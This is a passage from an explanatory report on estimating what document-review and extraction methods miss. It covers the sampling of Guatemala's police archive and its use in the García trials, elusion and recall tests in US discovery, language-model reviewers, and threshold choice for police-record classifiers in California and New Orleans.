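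There was no list of documents to draw from. But the staff had an inventory of the shelves, cabinets, tables, sacks and patches of floor that held paper, with measurements of how much each one held. The team used it to draw documents in four stages:

1. It chose 20 to 23 rooms at random, giving rooms with more paper a higher chance.
2. It distributed 300 sampling points among the containers in those rooms, again according to the amount of paper.
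3. At each container, the coders measured the height, width and depth of the paper and multiplied each by a random number to get a point in space. They took the bundle, box or drawer at that point. If the point fell in empty air, they made a note and tried again.
4. They picked a random millimetre of the bundle's height and took the set of papers there, such as a stapled report or a case file, along with the next two sets.

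Each wave of sampling took two to three weeks and drew a small sample of the whole archive. The project could therefore have stopped after any wave and still had results, which mattered because nobody knew how long the money or political support would last. That worry was reasonable, since an August 2025 entry in the National Security Archive's *Guatemala Project Postings* describes the sampled archive as "all but abandoned" on its twentieth anniversary.

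### Moving paper and uncertain weights

While the coders were sampling, archivists were cleaning and reorganising the same rooms. By the time the coders reached the selected containers, about a fifth had been split, merged or lost track of. In February 2007, a sinkhole swallowed a street block less than a mile away, and the staff began packing the records into boxes in case they had to leave in a hurry. After nine waves, the team stopped selecting containers from the inventory and chose random points in the rooms instead, so it no longer mattered if paper moved between the inventory and the coders' visit.

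The weights were harder to calculate. A document with a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection stands for 5,000 documents, but the team often didn't know the exact chance. Shapiro, Guzmán and colleagues (2013), in *Weighting for the Guatemalan National Police Archive Sample*, explain that the chance depended on the empty space inside a container, which the coders could only estimate from how often their random points hit air. It also depended on the thickness of the two preceding sets of papers, because either could have brought a set into the sample, but nobody had measured them. The statisticians assumed that those two sets were as thick as the three sets they had.

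The weighted sample added up to more metres of paper than the inventory recorded, so the weights were scaled down to match. An extraction project can likewise check whether its weights add up to the number of pages it scanned.

The largest weight was also more than 460 times the median, so a single document could shift an estimate as much as hundreds of typical ones. The team capped the weights of 56 records, 0.7% of the total, which reduced the largest to 115 times the median. Capping makes estimates vary less from sample to sample, but it introduces some bias because the capped documents count for less than their calculated share.

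A project with numbered scans avoids most of these difficulties, since a computer can give every page exactly the same chance.

### What the sample found

The eleven waves produced about 18,000 documents. López and colleagues used them to estimate that the archive holds 46.1 million documents (95% confidence interval 40.9 to 51.2 million). About 36.5 million date from 1960 to 1996, and 19.9% of those (interval 17.6% to 22.3%) record at least one of the acts the project was looking for, such as a detention, a disappearance or a death.

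This is a good result, but it is less precise than the sample size suggests. The coders recorded data from 13,817 documents of the period, but because the documents were clustered and unevenly weighted, they provided roughly as much information as 1,100 independent documents. The margin of error was therefore about 2.3 points, when it would have been about 0.7 with independent, equally weighted documents.

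Estimates for small groups were much less precise. Guberek and Hedstrom's study of how the police recorded deaths between 1978 and 1986 uses 222 documents. They estimate that the police used only general words such as "dead" for 86% of the deaths mentioned in 1982, with a standard error of 8 percentage points, or a margin of error of about 16 points. That is precise enough to show that general terms dominated that year, but not to detect a small change from one year to the next.

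The sample also can't represent documents that the police lost, destroyed or never wrote. Guberek and Hedstrom cite the historian Kirsten Weld, who reports that archivists found no evidence of a systematic purge, but the police could still have left some acts out of the records.

### The García trial

Edgar Fernando García, a student and union leader, disappeared on 18 February 1984 after police detained him. In October 2010, two former officers, Héctor Roderico Ramírez Ríos and Abraham Lancerio Gómez, went on trial. Benetech (2010), the nonprofit to which HRDAG then belonged, called the prosecution the first case in Guatemala based mainly on documents from the archive.

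The prosecution relied on 667 documents that researchers had found by searching for material on García. A random sample could not have replaced that search, because a sample of 18,000 would most likely have contained none of the 667 relevant documents among 46 million. Guzmán used the random sample to show the attorney general's office how the 667 compared with the archive as a whole.

He found that the documents about García were much like other police documents in their authors, recipients, dates and legibility. This supported the prosecution's claim that they were ordinary police records, although a skilled forger could have copied those features. The main difference was that senior police units knew about more of them. These units had written or received 70% of the documents about García, compared with about 30% of the comparison sample.

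Guzmán acknowledged that the gap might not seem surprising, because the researchers had chosen the 667 documents for their content. Documents about a political operation would probably reach headquarters more often than documents about lost property or staff leave. A comparison with documents about other political detentions would have shown whether the leadership paid unusual attention to García. The prosecution didn't need that comparison to show that senior units knew a great deal about the operation, because the 70% figure was enough.

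The statistics could not establish who had taken García. When the defence lawyer asked Guzmán whether the documents proved that the two men were criminally responsible, the judges disallowed the question. They convicted both men of forced disappearance and sentenced each to 40 years in prison. HRDAG's *Guatemala 2011* overstates the verdict by describing them as guilty of "disappearing and murdering" García.

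The judges said after the trial that they had understood the statistics and found them relevant. They also ordered prosecutors to investigate further up the police hierarchy. Guzmán writes in Chance that they did so partly because the leadership knew about the García documents.

### The trial of the police director

That investigation led to a second trial in September 2013. The defendants were Héctor Bol de la Cruz, who had directed the National Police when García disappeared, and Jorge Alberto Gómez López, who had commanded the unit that detained García. Ball testified about the flow of documents between the director's office and the units below it. López and colleagues later updated Ball's estimates using the full sample.

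| From | To | Estimated documents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police corps | Director's office | 206,137 | 85,959 to 326,315 |
| Director's office | Police corps | 88,706 | 33,298 to 144,113 |
| Departmental headquarters | Director's office | 109,935 | 20,689 to 199,180 |
| Director's office | Departmental headquarters | 67,324 | 9,012 to 125,635 |

These intervals are very wide and overlap too much to establish that more documents went up the hierarchy than down. But even the lowest limit is about 9,000 documents, so the sample is strong evidence that the director's office and its units wrote to each other regularly, which was the question in dispute.

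HRDAG wrote in *Guatemala's Bol de la Cruz Found Guilty* (2013) that the records "prove that the chain of command was functioning". López and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the pattern was compatible with a police force under the effective control of its chief. Their wording fits the evidence better, because the number of letters between two offices doesn't show whether anyone obeyed them.

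It also does not connect the director to García. National Security Archive's *Guatemalan Court Convicts National Police Chief* (2013) reports that this connection came from other evidence. Velia Muralles, the police archive's own expert, presented hundreds of documents showing that both defendants had helped plan the operation and had been told of the capture. One was a reply to García's family, signed by Bol de la Cruz, saying the police had no record of him. A former officer of the unit testified that men from military intelligence had taken García away that night, and that his commander would have informed the director. The court sentenced both defendants to 40 years.

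## Estimating what the model missed

False negatives leave no entry to check. Many of them are in the discarded documents, and a project can estimate how many only by reading some of those documents.

The elusion rate is the share of the discard pile that was in fact relevant. Suppose a project has found 8,000 relevant documents and discarded 90,000 others. Its staff draw 2,000 of the discards at random, read them, and find ten that the model should have kept. The elusion rate is 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%, which implies about 450 missed documents in the whole pile. Recall follows from that:

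recall = found / (found + missed) = 8,000 / (8,000 + 450) ≈ 95%

Ten missed documents are too few for a precise estimate. The true elusion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24% to 0.92%, or about 220 to 830 missed documents, which puts recall at roughly 91% to 97%.

A low elusion rate, such as 0.5%, means little unless we also know how many relevant documents the project found. If it had found 400 instead of 8,000, the same sample would imply a recall of 47%. If only 0.5% of a collection is relevant, a program that discards every document has an elusion rate of 0.5% and a recall of zero.

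People also need to have confirmed that the 8,000 documents are relevant. If the 8,000 are unchecked output and the model's precision is 80%, the project has found only 6,400 relevant documents, and its recall is closer to 93%.

### Why somebody has to read the discards

People already read the documents the model kept, but the number of misses cannot be inferred from those documents without further assumptions, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Two collections could look identical and have the same relevant documents in the kept pile, even if nothing in the discard pile is relevant in one collection and everything is in the other. Someone who checks only the kept pile would see the same thing in both cases, so no calculation based on those checks can tell them apart.

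They also prove how much reading is unavoidable. Suppose a team wants to rule out *m* or more missed documents in a discard pile of *N*. If *m* relevant documents are scattered at random through the pile, a team that reads *T* of the *N* has at most a *mT*/*N* chance of hitting one. Any method that rarely passes a bad pile and usually passes a clean one therefore has to read, on average, at least

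(1 − *β* − *δ*) × *N*/*m*

discards when the pile is clean. Here *δ* is the chance of passing a pile with *m* or more misses, and *β* is the chance of failing a pile with none. A plain random sample in which nobody finds a relevant document does the job with about 3*N*/*m* at 95% confidence. Cleverer sampling can therefore cut the work to about a third at best, unless the team is willing to assume something about where the misses lie.

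Running another model over the discards is cheaper, and it can turn up real omissions. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes a project that screened research abstracts with four workflows, all of which rejected the same 209 records. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of those. The researchers reread the 13 and judged 11 clearly irrelevant and two worth checking in full. This identified two possible misses but set no upper limit on the total, because nobody had checked whether the other 196 were eligible.

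Recall is harder to estimate when relevant documents are rare. If 100 documents in a collection of 100,000 are relevant, a random sample of 2,000 from the whole would contain about two, too few to estimate recall. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, says elusion tests have joined or even displaced older measures, partly for this reason. But an elusion test is also weak here. If the model found 80 of the 100 and a sample of 2,000 discards contained none of the others, the result would still be consistent with as many as about 150 misses, so the project could claim only that recall was at least 35%. The Future Society/IEEE's 2023 guidelines, *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, warn that when prevalence is extremely low, there may be no sample that is both manageable and informative. For an ordinary keyword search, their default is to check 400 of the documents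 kept and 6,000 of those excluded.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

Elusion tests come from discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over the relevant documents it holds. Large companies have millions of emails, so their lawyers began using software to rank documents by likely relevance and reading only the top of the list. In 2012 Judge Andrew Peck wrote the first opinion approving this practice, in a case called Da Silva Moore. The other side then wanted to know how many relevant documents were among those nobody had read.

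Gilbert (2018), an order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, sets out an unusually complete method for estimating what was missed. The plaintiffs alleged that chicken producers had colluded to limit supply. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert had appointed Maura Grossman, an expert on this kind of software, as special master. The order includes a test for each side to run once it believes it has found substantially everything.

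The documents fall into three groups, and the party draws a random sample from each: 500 from those it coded as relevant, 500 from those a person read and rejected, and 2,000 from those the software excluded from human review. The party mixes the 3,000 documents together, and a lawyer who knows the case codes them again without knowing which group each came from or what anyone decided before. The calculation below follows the order's method but uses invented numbers.

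| Pile | Documents | Checked | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded relevant | 10,000 | 500 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Read and rejected | 30,000 | 500 | 25 | 1,500 |
| Never read | 200,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

Estimated recall is 9,000 out of 11,500, or 78%, give or take about 6 points. If the party had sampled only the documents nobody read, it would have reported 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. ACEDS also warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the reviewed piles too.

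A model can extract one name from a page and miss another. In the invented police report, the model found Fontaine but missed Hollis. The page was kept, so a sample of discarded pages could not reveal the omission. A project that extracts names therefore has to sample pages where the model found someone, as well as pages where it found no one and pages its filter dropped.

The order describes an estimated recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, though that would be a poor result for a lawyer looking for one particular officer. Recall isn't decisive under the order, because the content of the missed documents also counts. Ten missed copies of a newsletter matter less than one missed email about fixing prices. The party must give the other side a copy of every relevant document it missed in the sample, unless the document is privileged. An innocence project could judge its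 misses by their content too. Missing ten mentions of an officer does little harm if the table already lists that officer elsewhere in the case, but missing even one could deprive a prisoner of a lead if the table doesn't list the officer at all.

The protocol measures recall only against the documents that remained after keyword searches and other culling, and it assumes that somebody has already established that this collection is complete. If the keywords dropped a fifth of the relevant documents, a measured recall of 78% means an overall recall of about 62%. The same happens whenever a project applies filters in sequence. If a page filter keeps 90% of the relevant names and a model then finds 92% of those, the combined recall is about 83%.

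In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the two sides argued over whether to measure recall or elusion and how large the samples should be. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, the court required each producing party to disclose its end-to-end recall, meaning the share of all relevant documents in the collection that its method identified.

### Language models as document reviewers

By 2026, parties were using language models to make the final decision on each document, and courts were treating this as ordinary. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls *Schulte v. LinkedIn* the first federal decision to accept this use, though the plaintiffs never challenged it. They did ask for elusion estimates and error rates for LinkedIn's review of 204,444 documents. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and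 Gotler, 2026) explains that the court refused because the plaintiffs could not identify a specific deficiency.

A party that cannot see the discarded documents can show that something is missing only if a copy turns up somewhere else. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, rightly call the ruling reassuring for producing parties. Other courts have required more openness. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes one that let Uber inspect samples of the plaintiffs' social media posts and see which ones the plaintiffs had designated as responsive.

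The parties in *James v. Cerebras* (July 2026) negotiated a much stricter protocol. The plaintiffs are authors who allege that Cerebras, a chip company that also released language models, trained those models on pirated books. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), a party that uses a language model must disclose its prompts and report every change to them within three business days. It must also sample the documents the model excluded, at 95% confidence with a margin of 2 percentage points, and the elusion rate should not exceed 3%. Twigger's *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* adds that the party must report recall and precision, and must discuss and take corrective measures if the elusion rate exceeds 3%.

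Twigger, a lawyer who specialises in discovery, considers these numbers demanding, and they are compared with usual practice in the field. But plus or minus 2 points is a wide margin around a rate of 3%. In a discard pile of 90,000 documents, the estimate would range from 900 missed documents to 4,500.

A ceiling on elusion is also weak protection by itself, as a test of one of these tools shows. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a comparison on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. Grossman is the special master from the chicken case. A subject expert had read a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 as relevant. Relativity aiR, the tool LinkedIn used, found 64 of the 73 and 160 irrelevant documents, a recall of 87.7%. With only 73 relevant documents, its true recall could be anywhere from 78% to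 94%. An older process, in which software ranked the documents and junior lawyers decided which were relevant, found 47 of the 73, or 64.4%.

The elusion rates follow from those figures. The tool left behind 776 documents in the sample, nine of them relevant, for a rate of 1.2%. The older process left behind 880, 26 of them relevant, for a rate just under 3%. The older process would therefore have met the Cerebras ceiling despite missing more than a third of the relevant documents. That protocol also requires recall to be reported, which would reveal the shortfall.

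The comparison also shows that the results depend heavily on who reads the sample. The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert called relevant. When Cormack and Grossman gave them the final say over the documents that aiR selected, its recall fell from 88% to 59.5%. They point out that the expert can make mistakes too. If whoever reads the 2,000 sampled discards in the first example overlooks a third of the relevant ones, the sample contains 15 relevant documents rather than the ten found, and the estimate of missed documents should be about 675 rather than 450.

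Cormack and Grossman also ran their own method, a small classifier trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions. It did about as well as the language model and took only seconds on ordinary hardware once the text was prepared. A team working on California police files has built something similar.

### Looking for notices in 2.8 million pages

When a California police agency opens an internal investigation into an officer, it has to tell that officer in writing. The notice gives the investigation's start date, lists the original allegations, and shows that the officer was the subject rather than a witness, so researchers want to find it early. It is hard to find because it is usually inside a long scan of unrelated papers and its layout varies by agency. Andrews describes how the team tried to find the first page of every such notice among about 2.8 million pages, which were too many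 for people to read and too expensive to send to a large model.

The team first needed labelled examples. Random pages would have contained hardly any notices, so the team scored every page by how many of nine text patterns it matched, such as "internal affairs", "this is to inform you" or a memo header with a sergeant's name. The team then sampled pages with high, medium and low scores, taking more of the high-scoring ones, and limited the number from any one county so that the classifier would not learn a single department's template.

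GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the pages. If a person had checked a page, the person's label overrode the models' labels. This produced 1,648 labelled pages, of which 291 were notices.

The team trained a classifier on these labels that fits in one megabyte. It uses logistic regression, which gives each word and word pair a weight, adds up the weights on a page, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Early versions confused notices to the subject of an investigation with notices to witnesses, because both use much the same vocabulary. The team fixed much of this by adding features for who "you" refers to. In the final version, "you are the subject" has a weight of 1.53 and "you are a witness" has a weight of −1.27, compared with an average absolute weight of 0.32. A larger neural network was less stable on so few examples. Combining several classifiers gave no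 gain on pages that people had checked, although it had looked better at first.

For the final test, the team trained the classifier only on the 1,186 pages that no person had reviewed and ran it on the 462 pages that people had reviewed. Recall was 0.927 and precision 0.727. Those rates imply that the test pages included 109 notices, and that the classifier found 101 of them, missed eight, and flagged 38 other pages by mistake.

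A page counts as a notice if its score is above the threshold, and Andrews suggests different thresholds for different users. The counts here are calculated from the published rates.

| Use | Threshold | Notices found, of 109 | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete research dataset | 0.42 | 104 | 47 | 0.954 | 0.689 |
| Default setting | 0.50 | 101 | 38 | 0.927 | 0.727 |
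| Queue for human reviewers | 0.52 | 100 | 33 | 0.917 | 0.752 |
| Automatic extraction by a language model | 0.63 | 88 | 12 | 0.807 | 0.880 |

The threshold is lowest for a research dataset, because the dataset needs to be complete and people will review it later. It is highest for choosing pages to send to a language model, because every page sent costs money.

The differences at the lower end are small. Only four notices separate the research setting from the human queue, and with 109 notices in the test, a recall of 0.927 has a plausible range of about 0.86 to 0.97. The figures may also slightly overstate performance, because the team picked these thresholds from results on the same 462 pages, which were also among those it used to choose the type of classifier.

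### What lies below 0.1

About 2.6 million of the 2.8 million pages (91.4%) scored below 0.1. No test page in that range was a notice, and Andrews suggests that a project could automatically reject all those pages and focus on the roughly 241,000 in the middle.

The saving would be enormous, but the evidence for it is weak. At the default threshold the classifier correctly rejected 315 test pages, so at most 315 can have scored below 0.1. Even if those pages were a random sample of the 2.6 million, finding no notices among them would only show, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 0.95% of the 2.6 million are notices, which still allows for about 24,000. Only about 1,600 pages in the whole collection scored above 0.9.

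The real number of missed notices is probably far lower, since most pages in a police file look nothing like a notice and the classifier is good at recognising the usual wording. But this test is too small to establish that. To bring the limit down to 1,000, the team would have to read about 7,700 random pages that scored below 0.1 and find no notices, which would take about 260 hours at two minutes a page. A single notice among them would raise the limit to roughly 1,600. By Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's formula, with both error chances at 5%, even the best possible sampling plan would need about 2,300 pages on average.

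The team also chose the test pages by stratified sampling rather than taking a random sample. Andrews says the results therefore describe its labelled pages and are not "a corpus-wide estimate". This caveat matters most for the advice about rejecting the low scorers.

The team used the nine patterns to find pages for the test set, and both the patterns and the classifier rely on the recognised text. If the software garbled a faint or crooked notice, the page would match few patterns and be unlikely to enter the test set, and it would also get a low score from the classifier. The test set therefore probably underrepresents the notices that the classifier is most likely to miss. The human reviewers might also have mislabelled garbled notices that did get into the test, because their tool also displayed the recognised text. People who audit the low-scoring pages should look at the scanned images.

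If a full audit costs too much, the team could divide the low-scoring pages into groups and start with those that have very little recognised text or many nonsense words. Reading these would find garbled notices faster than sampling all the low-scoring pages at random, but the team would still have to sample the other groups to put an upper limit on the total number missed.

### Why precision falls when notices are rarer

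About 24% of the test pages were notices. In the full collection they are far rarer, which lowers precision, as in the earlier example of 1,000 pages. If *r* is recall, *f* is the share of other pages that the classifier wrongly flags, and *π* is the prevalence, then

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

On the test pages, *r* was 0.927 and *f* was 38 out of 353, or 10.8%. Suppose both stayed the same and only the prevalence changed.

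| Share of pages that are notices | Precision |
|---|---|
| 24% (the test pages) | 73% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

A reviewer who expected three good pages in every four would find one in twelve when 1% of pages are notices.

In the full collection, *f* can't be as high as 10.8%. That would mean about 300,000 false alarms, but only about 243,000 pages scored above 0.1, and the threshold was 0.5. A lower *f* is expected, because the team deliberately filled its test with pages that resemble notices, and most police records are easier to reject. The table is therefore too pessimistic, but nobody can tell by how much from the test alone. Even with an *f* of 1%, precision would be only about 8% if one page in 1,000 were a notice.

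The scores need the same caution. The team weighted training to favour recall, which raises the scores of doubtful pages. Andrews reports that only about one in five test pages with a score of 0.44 was a notice, even though notices are common among the test pages.

Precision is much easier to measure than recall, because the false alarms are all among the pages the classifier flagged. Reading 400 of those pages, chosen at random, would give the precision to within 5 points. The team hardly needs a sample for pages that scored above 0.9. In the test set, about 96% of these were notices, and the whole collection has only about 1,600 pages with scores that high, so a person could read them all in a week or two before anyone relied on them.

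### Checking against outside lists

All of these methods measure only what the model missed in the pages it had. To learn about files that an agency never released, a project needs a list that somebody else compiled.

The coalition that published the California files asks nearly 700 agencies for records every year, and some send only part of what they hold. HRDAG describes comparing the files that arrived with three California Department of Justice databases, which cover use of force, deaths in custody, and civilian complaints. If the state recorded a death in a county jail and no released file mentions it, the coalition knows which case to request and from which agency.

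The comparison itself relies on extraction. HRDAG's *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible* reports that the records arrived without useful labels, so language models first extracted key facts to help group the documents into cases, then extracted the details needed to match each case to the state's entries. An error in an extracted date can therefore make a released case look missing.

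Suppose the state lists 200 incidents for one sheriff's office, and the project matches 150 of them to released files, so the release appears to be 75% complete. If one released file in ten goes unmatched because the model misread the date or the victim's name, the office actually released files for about 167 incidents, or 83%. Looser matching would recover some of the missed matches, but it would also pair some unreleased incidents with the wrong file, which makes the office look more open than it was. Before accusing an agency of withholding records, a project should have someone search by hand for the cases that appear to be missing.

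An outside list can also be incomplete, often for the same reasons as the files. State databases depend largely on what agencies report, so an agency that hides an incident from the public may not have reported it to the state either. The incident would then be missing from both sources and would not affect the match rate. Estimating how many events no list recorded is a separate statistical problem, which overlapping lists can help solve under certain assumptions.

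A similar comparison could help find the missing notices. Every internal investigation should have produced one, so any case that contains an investigator's report but no page that the classifier flagged is worth checking. In some of these cases the agency will have left the notice out of the release, and in others the notice will be among the 2.6 million pages that scored below 0.1.

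## When one kind of error costs more than the other

A lower threshold on the California notice classifier would find more notices but raise more false alarms. The right threshold depends on which error does more harm, and two projects working on police files made opposite choices. The New Orleans team favoured recall because it expected to filter out false names later. The Police Records Access Project in California favoured precision because it planned to publish the results. Tarak Shah of HRDAG worked on both projects, so the difference probably comes from how each planned to use its data.

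### Opening California's police files

For decades California kept its police disciplinary files secret. The Right to Know Act of 2018 gave the public access to records of police shootings, force that killed or seriously injured someone, and certain kinds of misconduct that an agency had confirmed. A 2021 law added more kinds of misconduct. But anyone who wanted records still had to ask each agency separately. According to Shah, in *Building Tools for Police Accountability*, some agencies began shredding files before the first law took effect.

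Current's *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records* recounts that dozens of journalists filed hundreds of records requests shortly after midnight on 1 January 2019. The effort began with six newsrooms and grew to 40, according to Stanford's *New database makes once-secret police records accessible to the public* (2025), and universities, defence lawyers, innocence organisations and civil liberties groups also joined. The coalition sent requests to nearly 700 agencies, including sheriffs, prisons, coroners and school police, and sometimes had to sue. In Richmond the dispute was over whether a dog bite counts as "great bodily injury", and Current's *California news coalition launches database of police misconduct records* reports that the newsrooms won the records of 73 bites.

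The files arrived on paper, discs and hard drives, often with nothing to show which belonged together. One death could produce a police report, a coroner's report and a prosecutor's review, each from a different agency. Language models helped staff group the documents into cases, then read each case again to extract the date and type of incident. The project used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, both now long out of date.

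To test the models, staff read a sample of cases from every year and every type of agency, recorded the dates and types themselves, and compared their answers with the models' output. HRDAG's *Millions of Pages of Police Use-of-Force Files Available through New Searchable Database* describes how the team kept labelling examples and revising the extraction until each published field met a high threshold for precision. According to the Police Records Access Project's description of its methods, people also reviewed every case that the model had put in the most damaging category, misconduct.

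Agencies are supposed to remove victims' private details before they release a file. But The Center Square's *California spent millions on a police transparency website* reports that some agencies blacked out officers' names and left in the home addresses of sexual assault victims. The project used models to find such details and keeps the affected files out of the public search, so some cases display no files.

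The database opened on 4 August 2025 on the websites of several newspapers and broadcasters, with about 1.5 million pages from 12,000 cases (CalMatters, 2025). People have since searched it more than eight million times, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Police Records Access Project*. One defence lawyer used it to find out that a sheriff's deputy had taken part in a beating that led to a large settlement.

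The project's state funding, nearly $7 million over three years, ran out in June 2026. The College Fix's *California stops funding UC Berkeley's police transparency website* (2026) quotes a state official who understood that other sources would cover the running costs of about $1.5 million a year. By May 2026, the newest case in the database was from September 2024. Lisa Pickoff-White, the project's director of research, mainly blamed uncooperative police departments. But checking also takes money, and a case that nobody has had time to check is missing from the database, just like one that a model overlooked.

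### From costs to a threshold

Suppose an entry has a probability *p* of being correct. Let *f* be the cost of a false positive and *m* the cost of a miss. Accepting the entry has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*f*, because it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Rejecting it has an expected cost of *pm*. Accepting is therefore better when

*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times worse than a false positive, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. If a false positive is 20 times worse than a miss, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. Elkan (2001) derives the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that it can be right to act on something that is probably false. For example, a lawyer may be right to follow up a name that has a 5% chance of belonging to a relevant officer.

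The rule applies to each entry, whereas a precision target applies to the whole table. Suppose 900 entries each have a 99% chance of being correct and another 100 have a 60% chance. The table's expected precision is 95.1%, which meets a 95% target. But if a false positive is 20 times worse than a miss, the team should reject all 100 doubtful entries, because each falls far below the rule's threshold of about 0.95.

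Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Suppose a team assigns a cost of 20 to missing an officer, because a prisoner stays in prison, and a benefit of 20 to finding the officer, because the prisoner goes free. This counts the prisoner's freedom twice and lowers the threshold from 1/21 to 1/41.

The larger practical difficulty is finding *p*. A language model usually returns a list of names without reliable probabilities. A team can estimate them by sorting the names into groups and checking a sample of each. It might find, for example, that 97% of the names preceded by a police title on the page are officers, but only 8% of the untitled names that appeared in just one of four runs are. With a threshold of 0.05, the team would keep both groups, and with 0.5 it would drop the second group.

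Like precision, these estimates depend on prevalence. Elkan shows how to adjust them from the test set to the full collection, provided that pages containing the fact look the same in both, and so do pages without it. The odds that an entry is correct change in proportion to the odds that a page contains the fact. If a quarter of the pages in the test set contain the fact but only one in 100 does in the full collection, the odds shrink by a factor of 33. An entry with an even chance of being correct in the test set then has a chance of about 3% in the full collection, which is below even the 0.05 threshold.

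### Why a beta of 2 is not a cost ratio

The New Orleans team compared its settings with the F-beta score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number:

F*ᵦ* = (1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*β*²*P* + *R*)

A *β* of 1 gives the F1 score, and a higher *β* puts more weight on recall. Ibrahim and Shah set *β* to 2 and described this as weighing recall twice as heavily as precision. That doesn't mean that one missed officer counts the same as two false names. In terms of true positives (TP), false negatives (FN) and false positives (FP), the score is

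F₂ = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

so each miss has four times the weight of a false name. The 2 describes a different property of the formula: when recall is twice precision, a small gain in either raises the score by the same amount.

F₂ weights a missed officer four times as heavily as a false name, but the number of extra false names that finding one more officer can offset depends on the score, because finding an officer also adds a true positive. Finding one more officer raises the score only if it adds fewer than 5/F₂ − 1 false names. That limit is four when the score is close to 1, about six when it is 0.69, and about 19 when it is 0.25. One more officer can therefore offset about three times as many false names for a model scoring 0.25 as for one scoring 0.69, although the officer matters just as much to the prisoner in both cases.

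Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, show the same effect for F1. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half of that best F1. By the same reasoning, the best threshold for F₂ is a fifth of the best F₂. A team whose best possible F₂ is 0.8 would accept names above 0.16, and one whose best is 0.4 would accept them above 0.08. Two innocence projects with the same view of the harms would therefore use different thresholds if blurrier scans lowered the best F₂ that one of them could reach.

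### One more officer, 393 more names

The 185-page court exhibit from New Orleans shows how much the weight given to each kind of error can matter. The last two columns add up each model's errors. Both count a false name as 1, but the first of the two counts a missed officer as 20 and the second as 500.

| Model | Officers found, of 32 | False names | F₂ | Cost if a miss = 20 | Cost if a miss = 500 |
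|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 58 | 0.69 | 98 | 1,058 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 29 | 165 | 0.45 | 225 | 1,665 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 28 | 204 | 0.39 | 284 | 2,204 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31 | 451 | 0.25 | 471 | 951 |

Sonnet found more officers than Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B and gave fewer false names, so it is better than both however the two kinds of error are weighted. Mixtral 8x7B found one more officer than Sonnet but gave 393 more false names, so it is the better choice only if missing an officer is more than 393 times as bad as listing a false name.

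A ratio that high isn't absurd when a false name takes a minute to check and missing an officer might keep someone in prison. But checking all 482 names on the Mixtral list would take eight hours. The lawyer could read the entire exhibit in just over six, at two minutes a page, and would probably find officers that no model had found. Checking Sonnet's 88 names would take an hour and a half. Filtering by role would shorten both lists.

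Mixtral 8x7B found one more officer than Sonnet, but the two models missed different officers. HRDAG's lists of unmatched names show that Sonnet missed Samuels and Carole, while Mixtral missed Walley Goodey. Merging the two models' lists would give all 32 officers and at most 509 false names. Adding Mixtral's list to Sonnet's would therefore yield two more officers and at most 451 more false names, or about 225 for each additional officer.

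If the table recorded every page that mentions an officer, lawyers might more easily recover missed names like Carole's, without any change to the model. His name appears on page 22 in a list of detectives that includes Gebbia and Davillier, both of whom Sonnet found. With that page recorded, a lawyer checking Gebbia's entry would probably see Carole's name beside his.

With newer models, reducing one kind of error should increase the other less. Walia and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to extract the race of arrested people from police reports, with a recall of 92.8% and a precision of 92.3%. At those rates, the model would miss about 72 of every 1,000 correct labels and add about 77 wrong ones. Reading a labelled box on a form is easier than finding every officer in a long exhibit, so these figures don't show how well GPT-5.5 would do on the New Orleans files.

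### The case for recall

The New Orleans argument, with its unstated steps filled in, runs as follows:

1. If the model misses an officer, no later step can recover the name.
2. Comparing the output with LLEAD, the Louisiana police database, will remove many of the false names.
3. Nobody will act on a name before that comparison.
4. A missed officer can leave an innocent person in prison, while a false name that somebody removes costs only time.
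5. Therefore, the team should accept many false names to find one more officer.

The team could recover a missed officer later by running a better model over the same pages, or a lawyer could do so by searching the recognised text for a surname. But somebody would first have to suspect that a name is missing, and an empty row gives them no reason to. Later recovery is therefore unlikely enough to support a strong preference for recall.

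The filter is the weak point. When Ibrahim and Shah described it in 2023, it was the last of five planned stages, and the team was still working on the third. They didn't report how many false names it removed, and neither did HRDAG in its later tests. Planning to add a filter doesn't justify accepting many false names until someone has run it and counted how many remain.

The filter also removes real officers. Ibrahim and Shah acknowledged that some officers in the files would be missing from LLEAD, and accepted this because they were interested in officers they could track there. If LLEAD contained 80% of the officers in the files, the comparison would reduce a recall of 92% to about 74%.

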